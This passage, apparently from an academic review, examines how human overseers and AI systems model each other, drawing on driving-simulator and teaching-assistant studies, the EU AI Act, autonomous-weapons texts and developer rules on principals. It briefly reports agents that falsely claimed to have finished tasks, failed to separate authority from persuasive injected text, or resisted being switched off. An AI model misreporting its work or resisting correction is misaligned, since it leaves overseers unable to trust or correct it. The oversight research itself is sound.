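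In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) make the stronger claim that autonomous systems cannot share situation awareness with people at all. They distinguish knowing that one is in the same situation as someone else from understanding that situation in the same way. They argue that autonomous systems lack a wide enough range of responses, cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no feedback that works like pain and pleasure.

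This is a conceptual argument, and the point about reasoning looks weak for current language models, which can compare alternative plans and their likely results. The argument also matters less for compatibility than for awareness in a fuller sense. Lindley and colleagues use an agent's "understanding" to mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, so a car can meet the handover rule in this sense whether or not it is aware of anything.

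Two differences between human teams and human-AI teams are harder to dismiss. Soldiers whose measured networks overlap by only 20% still share a language, a human body and years of ordinary experience, which questionnaires don't measure because everyone takes them for granted. AI systems may not share this background, so a 20% overlap between a person and a machine could be much less safe. Human teammates are also often peers, whereas an overseer has authority over the AI system. A team's average score gives no special weight to whether the system knows that the overseer can stop it.

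The general lessons are more likely than the numbers to apply to an overseer and an AI agent. Partners need compatible expectations about who will do what, they can benefit from knowing different things, and they may wrongly believe that they agree. The correlation of 0.44 for complementary knowledge should not be used to predict how well an overseer and an AI agent will perform.

### Shared error and lost independence

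Compatibility cannot replace accuracy, because two compatible models can contain the same error. This is especially likely if one is copied from the other. For example, if a warehouse manager learns the stock levels only from an AI agent's reports, her agreement with the agent is no evidence that either of them is right about the stock.

A related objection is that an overseer who comes to agree too much with an AI system can lose her independent judgement, even if she becomes more accurate. Suppose the system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. The overseer judges every case herself and is right 80% of the time, whether the system is right or wrong. She therefore disagrees with 80 of its wrong decisions and 180 of its right ones. After a year of working with the system, she has learned to reach the same decision as it does in every case. She is now right 90% of the time,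 but she no longer disagrees with any of its wrong decisions.

| | Independent overseer | Overseer who always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Her own accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 100% |
| System errors she notices | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Right decisions she questions | 180 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

The overseer's accuracy and her agreement with the system have both improved, but she has become useless as a check on it. *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork* (Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk) mentions a similar risk in human teams, where too much similarity may lead to groupthink, in which members stop examining alternatives because they want to avoid conflict. The independent overseer, however, has to look into 260 disagreements to find 80 errors, which may be reasonable for benefit claims but is impossible in a car at motorway speed.

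It is best to decide separately for each question how much agreement to aim for. Harbers and colleagues propose that designers specify how much knowledge a team should share, about what, and among which members. In one of their examples, all members must share at least 90% of their intentions, while only the two leaders need to know what the others can do. They also describe a rule requiring agents to announce an action before taking it.

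For oversight, this suggests that the overseer and the AI system should agree almost completely on who is acting, what the system is about to do and who may stop it. But the overseer should form her own view of whether the action is wise, if possible before she sees the system's. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which designs that prompt people to think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI but demanded more effort.

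The two parties still need to know where they disagree. If a doctor rejects the treatment an AI system recommends and the system has no record of this, it may plan its next steps as if the patient had received that treatment. Once the system records her decision, the two can coordinate even if its assessment still favours the treatment she rejected.

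## Measuring the two directions in people working with AI

To find out whether an overseer and an AI system have compatible models of each other, researchers have to measure both models in the same interaction. Most experiments measure only one. For instance, Steyvers and colleagues tested people's judgements of language models, and Suzgun and colleagues tested how language models handle users' beliefs. The few studies that cover both directions mostly record people's own sense, which can be wrong, of how well they understand the system and how well it understands them.

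### The Delft driving simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of drivers of a partly automated car. The researchers, a Delft University of Technology team that included Cavalcante Siebert, turned three of the four properties of meaningful human control into statements that drivers could rate after a short drive.

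The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. They drove 1.4 km of rural road, overtaking slower cars and motorcycles with oncoming traffic. The car kept to 50 km/h and they had no pedals, so they could only steer. In every automated trial, the car at some point steered into the path of a motorcyclist without giving any warning, and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and that they must intervene when it behaved unsafely.

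After one trial of manual driving, each participant completed eight automated ones, four in each of two modes:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. The driver can feel what the automation is trying to do and continuously corrects it.
- In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver pushes hard enough, the automation lets go, and it gradually takes over again once she has stopped pushing for more than a second.

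After each trial, participants rated several statements from 1 to 10. Three concerned the second property, on representations, and the researchers labelled them "AV understood me", "I understood AV" and "working together" (AV stands for automated vehicle). The researchers then compared the ratings with what had happened in the trial, including how much the driver and the automation had steered against each other. They measured this conflict by multiplying the two turning forces whenever these opposed each other. If the driver steers left with a force of 2 and the car steers right with a force of 1.5, the conflict at that moment is 3, and if both steer left, it is zero.

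George and colleagues predicted that more conflict would be associated with lower ratings on all three statements. The slopes below come from models that also accounted for the control mode and differences between participants. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no relationship.

| Rating | Slope for steering conflict | p-value |
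|---|---|---|
| AV understood me | −0.344 | 0.001 |
| I understood AV | −0.130 | 0.203 |
| Working together | −0.110 | 0.307 |

Only the first prediction held. It was also the only one of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour that the data confirmed. The link remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the risk of a fluke among 15 tests, which multiplies the p-value by 15 to give 0.015.

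Conflict may affect drivers' understanding of the car as well as their feeling of being understood. The slope of −0.130 with a p-value of 0.203 implies a standard error of about 0.1, so the true slope could plausibly be anywhere between −0.33 and 0.07. The steep end of that range is close to the slope for "AV understood me". With more drivers, the second and third predictions might also have held.

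The comparison of the two modes gives another hint that one direction can change without the other. Participants gave shared control higher ratings for "I understood AV" and "working together", but not for "AV understood me". One plausible reason is that they could learn more about the car through the wheel in shared control, while the car did not adapt to them in either mode. This analysis was exploratory, though, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

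Shared control also seems to have made the failures less dangerous, since the car's time to collision with the motorcyclist stayed longer (p = 0.03). Drivers reacted much faster under shared control, but the researchers defined the moment of reaction differently in the two modes, so the gap in reaction times is harder to interpret.

### Feeling understood and being understood

The automation in this experiment followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, with the same settings for everyone. In traded control, it responded to whether the driver was pushing the wheel, but it had no information about where she wanted to go or what she had noticed. George and colleagues write that the car "never truly 'understands' the driver". Participants still felt understood to different degrees, depending on how much the automation's forces opposed their own.

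In the earlier notation, "AV understood me" measures H(A(H)), the driver's belief about the car's model of her, rather than A(H), the model itself. The car in this study had hardly any model of the driver. "I understood AV" likewise measures the driver's confidence in H(A), her model of the car, and "working together" measures a feeling of compatibility. George and colleagues left out the question of whether the driver's intentions actually matched the automation's, because the automation's path did not depend on the driver.

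Low conflict can have several causes. The car may have modelled the driver well, or its designers may have chosen a path that most people like. The driver may also have gone along with whatever the car did, which is the worrying case for a supervisor. Someone who rests her hands on the wheel and lets it turn produces no conflict.

George and colleagues infer that designers might create a feeling of mutual understanding just by tuning the steering carefully, without making the car adapt to the driver. Gentle steering is valuable in itself. But suppose a driver has passed one motorcyclist and plans to stay out and pass a second. If a smooth drive has convinced her that the car knows this, she may not be ready when it moves back in between the two motorcyclists.

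Feelings of control were no more reliable. Participants who reacted later to the failures tended to report more control (slope 0.238, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This result would not remain statistically significant after the strict correction for 15 tests. George and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a late reaction requires a bigger corrective action, which feels more like being in control. They warn that feeling in control does not show that a person has the ability or authority that control requires.

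The researchers present these results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation, not as findings about drivers in general. Participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36, and often had little experience of automated cars. Nobody was in real danger, and a single question measured each complex idea. Both control modes were simple versions without warnings or requests to take over, and about 14 minutes of driving is too short to show how people adapt over days. The driver could also always see what the automation had missed. The pattern might be different if the car detected something the driver had missed, and the researchers suggest testing this next.

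### Mutual theory of mind

Some researchers study the two directions together under the name "mutual theory of mind". Wang and Goel (2022), in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, describe it as a loop with three stages. The AI system infers what is on the user's mind from what she writes. She recognises from its reply how it has interpreted her and changes her view of the system. Her next message lets the system revise its interpretation. For example, a student tells a classmate-matching agent about her courses and her love of hiking, and the agent suggests a hiking group. She realises that it has given her hobby too much weight and replies that she wants a study partner.

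*Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) explores mutual theory of mind through fictional stories about future assistants. In its account, "mutual" adds three things to an ordinary theory of mind: the human's understanding of what the AI knows about her, H(A(H)); the AI's representation of her mental model of it, A(H(A)); and the ability of each to update and correct errors through interaction. The full concept therefore covers all four models in the notation, but no single experiment has measured them all.

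*Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports the first main experiment, which took place in an online class at Georgia Tech with 376 students. A virtual teaching assistant called Jill Watson answered questions about deadlines, exams and course rules on the class forum for ten weeks. It chose its answers from a set written in advance and could not learn from the students. In six surveys, about two weeks apart, students rated how human-like, intelligent and likeable it was.

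Wang and colleagues tested whether a system could estimate people's opinions of it from the way they write to it, which would give it a rudimentary A(H(A)). They matched students' questions with the same students' next survey answers, 551 pairs in all, and fitted formulas linking features of the language to the ratings. Questions that were easier to read and more varied were associated with better opinions of the assistant. Longer and more complex questions were associated with worse opinions, contrary to what the researchers expected. They suggest that the assistant may have failed on complicated questions, lowering students' opinions of it.

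The formulas fitted the data closely, but that does not show how well they would work for a new class. Jill Watson never used them, because the researchers did the analysis afterwards. A student's opinion of the assistant is also only a small part of an H(A). When one student asked Jill Watson to predict what share of the class would get an A, it replied with a link to a course survey. Another student could read that exchange, rate the assistant as unintelligent and still not know which questions it answers well.

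Students' ratings of the assistant's intelligence and human-likeness also shifted over the term, by about a third of a standard deviation between the second and fifth surveys, although the assistant had not changed. An overseer's H(A) can evidently change even when the system stays the same, so measuring it once is not enough.

A later experiment that Wang and Goel summarise examined how people respond when a system gets them wrong. The researchers interviewed 20 students and surveyed another 198, showing each a personality description that an AI had supposedly inferred. The researchers had written the descriptions themselves, making them accurate or inaccurate based on what they knew of the person's real personality. Some interviewees who got an inaccurate description found some truth in it, and some blamed themselves for the mismatch. As in the Delft simulator, people reacted to an A(H)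 that did not exist. Their willingness to accept a false description matters for oversight because developers may rely on users to correct the system's model of the user.

### A language model as a teammate

Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing a real A(H). In their experiment, people worked in real time with a language-model agent in a shared workspace. The researchers varied whether the agent had a component for inferring what its human partner was thinking. They also varied who could message whom.

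The component did not significantly affect the team's performance, but it helped people understand the agent and feel understood. Teams did worse when messages could go both ways, and most participants thought talking added to their workload.

Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, see these results as evidence that good collaboration does not require an AI system to have a theory of mind. They think people's better understanding of the agent is what mattered. But people understood the agent better when it had the component for modelling them, so the result equally suggests that an A(H) can improve an H(A). An overseer needs that improvement even if the team's score stays the same. The lack of an effect on performance also comes from one fast task, and two-way messages might be worth the time they take in slower work with higher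 stakes, such as approving an agent's changes to a hospital's records.

Yin and colleagues make a more convincing criticism of the usual way to test machines for theory of mind, which is to give a language model short stories about other people and ask what the characters believe. They cite a review that found that 75.5% of such measures cover only beliefs, leaving out desires, intentions and emotions, and that evaluations use fixed scenarios that the model observes from outside. They also cite a test in which GPT-4 answered about 90% of questions about mental states correctly, but got about 50% right when it had to predict behaviour and 15% when it had to judge whether behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap still shows why a score on the first kind of question is weak evidence of how well a system will do in joint work, where it has to use what it has inferred about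 its partner while the partner is reacting to it.

Yin and colleagues go further and argue that language models only match patterns and do not reason. That claim is less plausible now than when they made it, but their criticism of the tests does not depend on it.

### Recording both sides

One obstacle to better tests is that records of joint work usually show what people said and did but not what they were thinking. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared nine other datasets on collaboration and AI agents and found that none recorded the collaborators' mental models, so they built one that does.

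The study used the Map Task, in which one person has a map with a route and the other has the same map without the route. The pair must reproduce the route on the second map by exchanging text messages. Twenty-five pairs took part. The software interrupted them when the route was 25%, 50% and 75% complete and asked for a short spoken report of the team's goal, the partner's intention and their own reasoning. Afterwards, participants went through their actions one by one and labelled each in the same terms, using the spoken reports as reminders. They labelled 2,987 actions in total.

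In some pairs, the person with the route could watch the other one draw. In Chen and colleagues' training set, which was the larger part of the data, participants in those pairs labelled their partner as having understood and being aligned with them in 66% of actions on average, compared with 49% in the other pairs. Being able to see the same drawing seems to make people feel better aligned, though the labels are again participants' own impressions.

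Chen and colleagues also asked six language models to predict what people would do next and how they would label it. The labels helped the models predict behaviour, but the models remained poor at inferring people's reasoning. The models read records of two people working together, so the test does not show how well a model and its own partner would understand each other.

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in conversations between users and AI assistants. They labeled each message by whether the speaker treats either party as having a mind. "What do you think?" counts as a user attributing a mind to the assistant, and "It sounds like you have a great plan" counts as the assistant attributing one to the user. About 34% of users' messages in their data attributed a mind to the assistant.

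The users in that study were language models playing assigned characters. Anxiety about close relationships raised attribution by 13.4 percentage points on average, but the increase ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user. Yan and colleagues therefore treat their results as hypotheses to test on people. The measure also records only whether someone attributes a mental state, not whether the attribution is right, so it would count an assistant telling a worried user that she sounds calm.

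The instruments capture different things, and few of them capture a model's accuracy:

| Study | What it measured on the human side | What it measured on the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | feelings of understanding the car and being understood by it | nothing, as the controller had no real model of the driver |
| Wang and colleagues | opinions of the assistant | how closely formulas could fit those opinions |
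| Zhang and colleagues | understanding of the agent and feeling understood | the effect of adding a component that models the partner |
| Chen and colleagues | each person's account of the goal, her partner's intention and her own reasoning | how well language models predict those accounts as observers |
| Yan and colleagues | how often simulated users treat the assistant as having a mind | how often assistants treat the user, or themselves, as having one |

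### A joint test

A better test would put the same questions to both parties and work in four steps:

1. Pause the task and ask the overseer and the AI system the same questions about the system, the overseer and the situation.
2. Score each party's answers against the facts. This measures accuracy.
3. Score the two sets of answers against each other. This measures agreement, for which the formula for sharedness would serve.
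4. Ask each party to predict the other's answers, and score the predictions against what the other party answered. This measures mutual awareness.

Suppose researchers pause a simulator like the one in Delft just as the car begins to turn towards the motorcyclist. This car, unlike the one in Delft, keeps an explicit model of its driver. The answers are invented:

| Question | Fact | Driver's answer | Car's answer | Driver's prediction of the car's answer | Car's prediction of the driver's answer |
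|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a motorcyclist alongside? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does the driver want to return to her lane now? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the automation steering? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the driver watch for hazards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The driver gets all four questions right and the car gets two, so they agree on two. Her predictions show a danger that is not visible in these scores, which make her seem well equipped to supervise. She thinks the car has detected the motorcyclist and knows she wants to stay out, so she may wait for it to correct itself. If researchers had asked her a moment earlier whether the car understood her, she might well have given it a high rating.

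Agreement between the two parties can inflate their prediction scores. In this example, each party predicts that the other will answer as it does, and gets half the predictions right because they agree on half the questions. A pair that agreed on 90% of questions would score 90% this way without either party having any model of the other. Researchers should therefore look mainly at the questions on which the two disagree, where both parties in this example get every prediction wrong.

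None of the studies above carries out the fourth step with a person and an AI system working together. Chen and colleagues come closest, since each person labelled both her own reasoning and her partner's intention, but both partners were human. Drivers in the Delft study also rated the other party's understanding, but they reported a general feeling about it rather than committing to an answer that could turn out to be wrong. That study also omits the second step for both parties' models.

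The test has practical difficulties. Asking a driver whether there is a motorcyclist alongside will make her look for one, so researchers would have to blank the screen before asking and discard the rest of the trial. For some questions, such as what she wants, researchers have to treat her own answer as correct. The scores also do not measure compatibility directly. To learn which mismatches lead to accidents, researchers would have to let other trials run uninterrupted.

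Getting answers from the AI system is a separate problem. A simple controller cannot answer questions, so researchers would have to work out its answers from the information it stores. The Delft controller would have had no answer to the question about what the driver wanted, even if its drivers felt well understood. A language model can answer any question, but it may not act on what it says, as GPT-4's results suggest. Researchers would also have to check that its behaviour changes along with its answer when a fact about the overseer changes.

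## Which direction laws, design methods and AI developers emphasise

Researchers have not yet learned to measure both models, but regulators, engineers and AI companies already have to decide what an overseer must know about a system, what the system must take into account about her, and who makes sure the two fit together. Laws mostly concern the human's model of the AI, H(A), while AI developers' rules mostly concern the AI's model of the human, A(H). A few design methods and one set of rules for cars cover both.

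### Laws on what overseers must understand

The amended *Article 14* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets the rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide benefit claims. The provider, the company that develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

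A duty to enable understanding is weaker than a duty to achieve it, because a provider could supply a clear manual and a good interface to an overseer who still cannot tell which decisions are likely to be wrong. *Article 26*, from the same European Commission edition, partly fills this gap by obliging the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither article requires anyone to test whether a particular overseer can predict the system's errors. Article 14 also mentions only the system's capacities and limitations, so it covers the system's goals at most indirectly, through a duty to let overseers detect "unexpected performance".

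Article 14 requires very little A(H). A stop button has to work when somebody presses it, but the system need not represent who pressed it or why. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers have to watch for this tendency in themselves, since the system need not detect, for example, that an overseer has approved each of the last fifty recommendations within two seconds.

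These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs a fraud-scoring system in mid-2027 could therefore use it for three years before Article 14 applied.

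The same regulation weakened a more general duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Legislators justified the change by citing the cost to smaller companies. As a result, the law's requirement for a good H(A) depends even more on Article 14.

The latest United Nations text on autonomous weapons also puts its demands on people, but less precisely. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the final wording is "control and human judgment". According to another transcript, Greece accepted this wording because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

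The group's previous draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), shows why such control would require an H(A). It allowed the use of autonomous weapons only in line with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Proportionality, for instance, forbids attacks that would cause harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander cannot judge this in advance without predicting what the weapon will do, so she needs an H(A) even if no clause mentions one.

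States disagree about whether the words on control add anything to existing law. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that follows disarmament talks, explains that the group's chair had moved these words from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. But in a third United Nations transcript, Turkey said it reads them as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control. If that reading prevails, commanders will need to understand these weapons only as well as the law already required.

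The text's legal future is just as unclear, because any one state can still block a binding version. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November conference removed one commitment after another to reach consensus, and ended without a treaty mandate. After Russia refused the word "negotiate", the conference replaced it with "elaborate" and also deleted the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

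### Developers' rules on instructions and intent

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions. It is mainly a demand on A(H), since a system must have information about what people want before it can act on that information. Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to get it. AI companies also describe in ordinary language how their models should interpret and rank people's instructions.

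The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude names Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users as the three kinds of "principal" whose instructions count. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not unconditionally. Instructions inside an email or a web page count only as information. OpenAI's Model Spec has a stricter ranking, a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. It also gives no authority by default to quoted text, attachments or tool outputs.

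Both documents therefore separate authority from persuasiveness, which the agents tested by Shapira and colleagues often failed to do. They also address intent. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes what a person asks for from her deeper goal and from the unstated standards she expects an answer to meet. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it finds but not necessarily fix them. She probably also wants the program to stay in the same programming language, even if she wouldn't think to say so. The distinction between request and deeper goal is close to that between proximal and distal reasons, and the constitution sensibly limits how far Claude may act on the distal ones.

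The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even when Claude is confident in its own judgement. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give a model mistaken values without the model being aware of it. The overconfident robot in the off-switch game showed the same danger.

These rules are targets for training, so they are not evidence about what any model represents. They also support H(A), because both companies ask their models to be open about their reasoning and uncertainty. But the rules don't require users to learn anything, even if they misunderstand the model completely, and leave it to the model to detect their confusion.

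### Methods that cover both directions

Coactive design is a method for designing teams of people and machines, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports its main principles. Team members should be able to observe, predict and direct one another, and to take over one another's tasks when something goes wrong. Because the first three are mutual, each makes two demands. In a partly automated car, they might look like this:

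- **Observability.** The driver can see that the car has lost track of the lane markings, and the car can detect that she has let go of the wheel.
- **Predictability.** She knows whether the car will brake for a stationary lorry, and the car has a realistic estimate of how long she needs to take over.
- **Directability.** She can overrule the steering, and the car can ask her to take the wheel.

Designers who use the method go through a job step by step and ask who could do each step, who could help, and what each party would need to see, predict or direct for the help to work. They therefore design the fit between the two parties directly, instead of relying on two good components to work well together. The method suits a car or a rescue robot, whose tasks designers can list, but it is harder to apply to an office agent that may get tasks nobody anticipated.

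Calvert's own framework is less balanced. One of its nine principles for putting meaningful human control into practice is that the roles of the person and the system should be explicit and clear. The framework gives designers a detailed way to trace who can influence a system, from the user to the regulator, but leaves it to specialists in AI design to work out how a system comes to respond to human reasons. It also includes learning from experience by both the user and the system, which is desirable for each separately but can make them less well matched.

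Hua Shen and colleagues introduced the phrase "bidirectional human-AI alignment" in a 2024 review of more than 400 papers. It covers both aligning AI with people and aligning people with AI. The second means helping people understand AI systems, use them critically and adapt to them. The framework is useful for showing that research on values and research on users belong together. But it describes a continuing process and gives no criterion for when people and AI are aligned. "Aligning people with AI" could therefore include an overseer who learns to agree with every decision her system makes and so catches none of its errors.

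UN Regulation 171 makes both kinds of demand legally binding. It covers driver assistance systems that can steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for driving. Manufacturers must tell drivers what the system can and cannot do, and must not describe it misleadingly. The car must also monitor whether the driver is engaged, using signs such as her hands and gaze. If she seems disengaged, it must warn her with increasing urgency and, if she does not respond, come to a stop.

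These rules address both weaknesses of the car in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' running example. They would have helped the driver who was looking at her phone, but would do less for the man who waited for the car to brake, since his eyes were on the road. Accurate information from the manufacturer might have corrected his belief beforehand that the car would brake. However, the regulation does not require the car to estimate what its driver expects of it, which would take a second-order model.

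### Anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux, contains the most detailed proposal for AI agents, the "normative agenda" described earlier. The leader of a research group writes this agenda for the agent that handles her correspondence, and revises it after inspecting the agent's work.

Baum and colleagues begin from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the computer, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is impractical when an agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If the group leader checks every reply before it goes out, she gains little from the agent, and if she reads only periodic summaries, she will find out about many harms too late. Baum and colleagues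 therefore shift most of her effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Some harms become visible only across many actions. In one of their examples, the agent declines meetings for reasons that are each defensible, such as short notice, but most of the people it turns away are students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a month it declines 30 of 60 requests from students and 10 of 140 from other people, which is half of the students' requests and about 7% of everyone else's. The group leader would object strongly to this pattern, because supervising students is part of her job, but she could read any one refusal and find nothing wrong with it.

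The agenda has four kinds of content:

1. Purposes, such as keeping her correspondence up to date, and which of them comes first when they conflict.
2. Limits on authority, such as which files the agent may send and to whom.
3. Considerations to weigh when no rule settles a case, such as her commitment to her students.
4. Triggers for referring a matter to her, such as an unusual request or a sign that the agent's behaviour is drifting.

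The considerations are defaults that further facts can override. For example, the agent may normally decline a journalist's unsolicited request, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. The agenda should therefore keep the reasons for its defaults, because a list of rules without reasons would not help the agent recognise an exception.

Many of these reasons come from the group leader's roles as a supervisor, a colleague and a member of a university. Baum and colleagues use this to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that we cannot tell who is responsible from reasons that everybody shares. Confidentiality may matter to everyone, but it is in this agenda because of her position, so she has to answer for how the agent handles it. They acknowledge that this reply works only where somebody has such a role.

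The agenda serves both directions. The agent must track it as a written part of its A(H), and the group leader improves her H(A) when she checks the agent's work against it. She may also discover wishes she had never written down, such as for stricter confidentiality than her university requires. But the agent can follow the agenda perfectly and still serve her badly if the agenda doesn't mention students.

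Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, each with its own answer to the question of who is responsible:

- **Specification failure.** The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable. The group leader never wrote that meetings with students matter, and she must answer for that.
- **Translation failure.** The software does not turn the agenda into something the agent can use. It might reduce "make time for students unless a deadline is close" to a ranking by how much notice people gave. The provider must answer.
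- **Compliance failure.** The agent acts against a usable agenda, for example by sending out a manuscript that the agenda told it to keep confidential. The provider must answer for this too.
- **Inspection failure.** Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda. The group leader must answer if she skipped the inspection, and the provider if its records were unreadable.

The hardest dispute is likely to be over whether the fault lies in specification or translation. When students lose their meetings, the provider can argue that the agenda was vague, and the group leader can argue that any competent assistant would have understood it. A record of how the agent interpreted the agenda would help settle this. The agent's own account would not be enough, because Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

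Harm can also occur when nobody has failed. Baum and colleagues argue that the group leader must still answer for it, meaning that the people affected can demand an explanation from her, whether or not she deserves blame. They hold her answerable because she had the opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, even if she couldn't have foreseen this instance. They also reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide up, so she and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

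This closes one kind of responsibility gap, since somebody always owes an explanation, but it leaves open who should pay compensation. An angry employer may not draw the philosophers' distinction between answering for a harm and being blamed for it, so the group leader could end up in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a product she did not build.

Under the proposal, an organisation could also write agendas and file inspection reports without controlling anything, and this work takes time that employers may not provide. The analysis covers one person supervising her own agents, not several people who share one. Nobody has tested the proposal in an experiment. The software would have to express the agenda as reasons, keep records that a person can realistically read, and apply revisions quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues think that current systems probably do not meet these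 conditions, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until the systems do.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Human's model of the AI | AI's model of the human | Fit between them | Who must secure the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers can understand capacities and limitations | The system responds to overrides and a stop command | No explicit demand | Nobody in particular |
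| UN text on autonomous weapons | Implied by the duty to judge attacks | No explicit demand | No explicit demand | Nobody in particular |
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | The AI is open about its reasoning | Whose instructions count and what they mean | The AI asks when intent is unclear | In practice, the AI |
| Coactive design | The person can observe and predict the machine | The machine can observe and predict the person | The main object of design | The designer |
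| Bidirectional alignment | People learn to understand and question AI | AI learns people's values | A two-way process without a criterion | Nobody in particular |
| UN Regulation 171 | Manufacturers inform drivers and do not mislead them | The car checks hands and gaze | Warnings when the driver seems disengaged | The manufacturer |
| Anticipatory oversight | The overseer inspects behaviour against the agenda | The agent tracks the agenda | Both refer to the same text | The overseer and the provider |

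### Why the emphasis differs

One explanation for this pattern is that laws can place duties only on people and organisations, while developers can shape only the model. The first half is correct, though incomplete. The laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines, as a Reuters report in ThePrint notes. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its statement to the weapons experts, *Box V* (2026), welcomed a paragraph stating that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

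But a law that places duties on manufacturers can still require their products to monitor the people using them, as UN Regulation 171 does for drivers. Article 14 is largely a rule about how companies must design their products, so it could also have required systems to detect inattentive overseers.

The second half is also too simple, since developers write manuals, design interfaces and set terms of use as well as training models. But they usually cannot train the overseers. A company whose model has millions of users does not know most of them, so making one model better at interpreting people is far cheaper than teaching all those people about the model.

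Academic definitions give a further reason for doubt. Academics face neither constraint, yet *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines meaningful human control by what people need, which is to understand how a system makes decisions and to have effective means to correct it. This emphasis probably comes from the concept's purpose. If the aim is to find a person who can properly be held responsible, it is natural to start with what that person knew and could do.

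Two practical differences seem to explain more. An inspector can easily check whether a car detects that its driver has closed her eyes, but not whether a chatbot has correctly inferred what its user wants. Lawmakers also have reasons to limit how much machines infer about people. The AI Act, for example, bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. UN Regulation 171 could require an A(H) because the driver's role is fixed, the relevant signs are measurable and a lapse can kill someone within seconds. If this is right, future laws on AI agents will probably require reliable records of who may instruct an agent well before they require the agent to understand anyone's intentions, since a list of permissions is easy to inspect and reveals little about a person's mind.

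### Who is responsible for the fit

Under the AI Act, the provider must make a system understandable and the deployer must find competent overseers, but neither has an explicit duty to check that the system and the overseers work together. In the earlier example, an update moved an AI system's errors from blurred medical scans to sharp ones. The provider may have improved the system's accuracy and documented the change, and the hospital may have trained its staff properly, but on the previous version. Both could have done roughly what the Act asks while the staff went on checking the wrong scans, much as in the earlier case of the programmers and commanders.

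Such problems can come to light under the Act, because deployers must monitor the systems they use and providers must collect information about how their products perform. Baum and colleagues propose that deployers write and maintain the agenda under Article 26, and that Article 14 require providers to build agents that can follow one. They leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a "substantial modification" of the system, which would make the deployer a provider, with all of a provider's duties. That prospect could discourage the organisations that take the fit most seriously from writing one.

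UN Regulation 171 comes closest to naming one responsible party, since it makes the manufacturer responsible for both what drivers are told and how the car monitors them. This works because one company controls the whole product. An office that uses an AI agent depends on one company for the model, perhaps another for the software around it, and its own managers for training and permissions. Developers' rules leave the remaining mismatches for the model to resolve by asking questions, but the model cannot be held responsible if it fails to ask. A deployer could assign responsibility itself by giving one person the authority to delay an update until the overseers have shown, on new cases, that they can still predict the system's errors.
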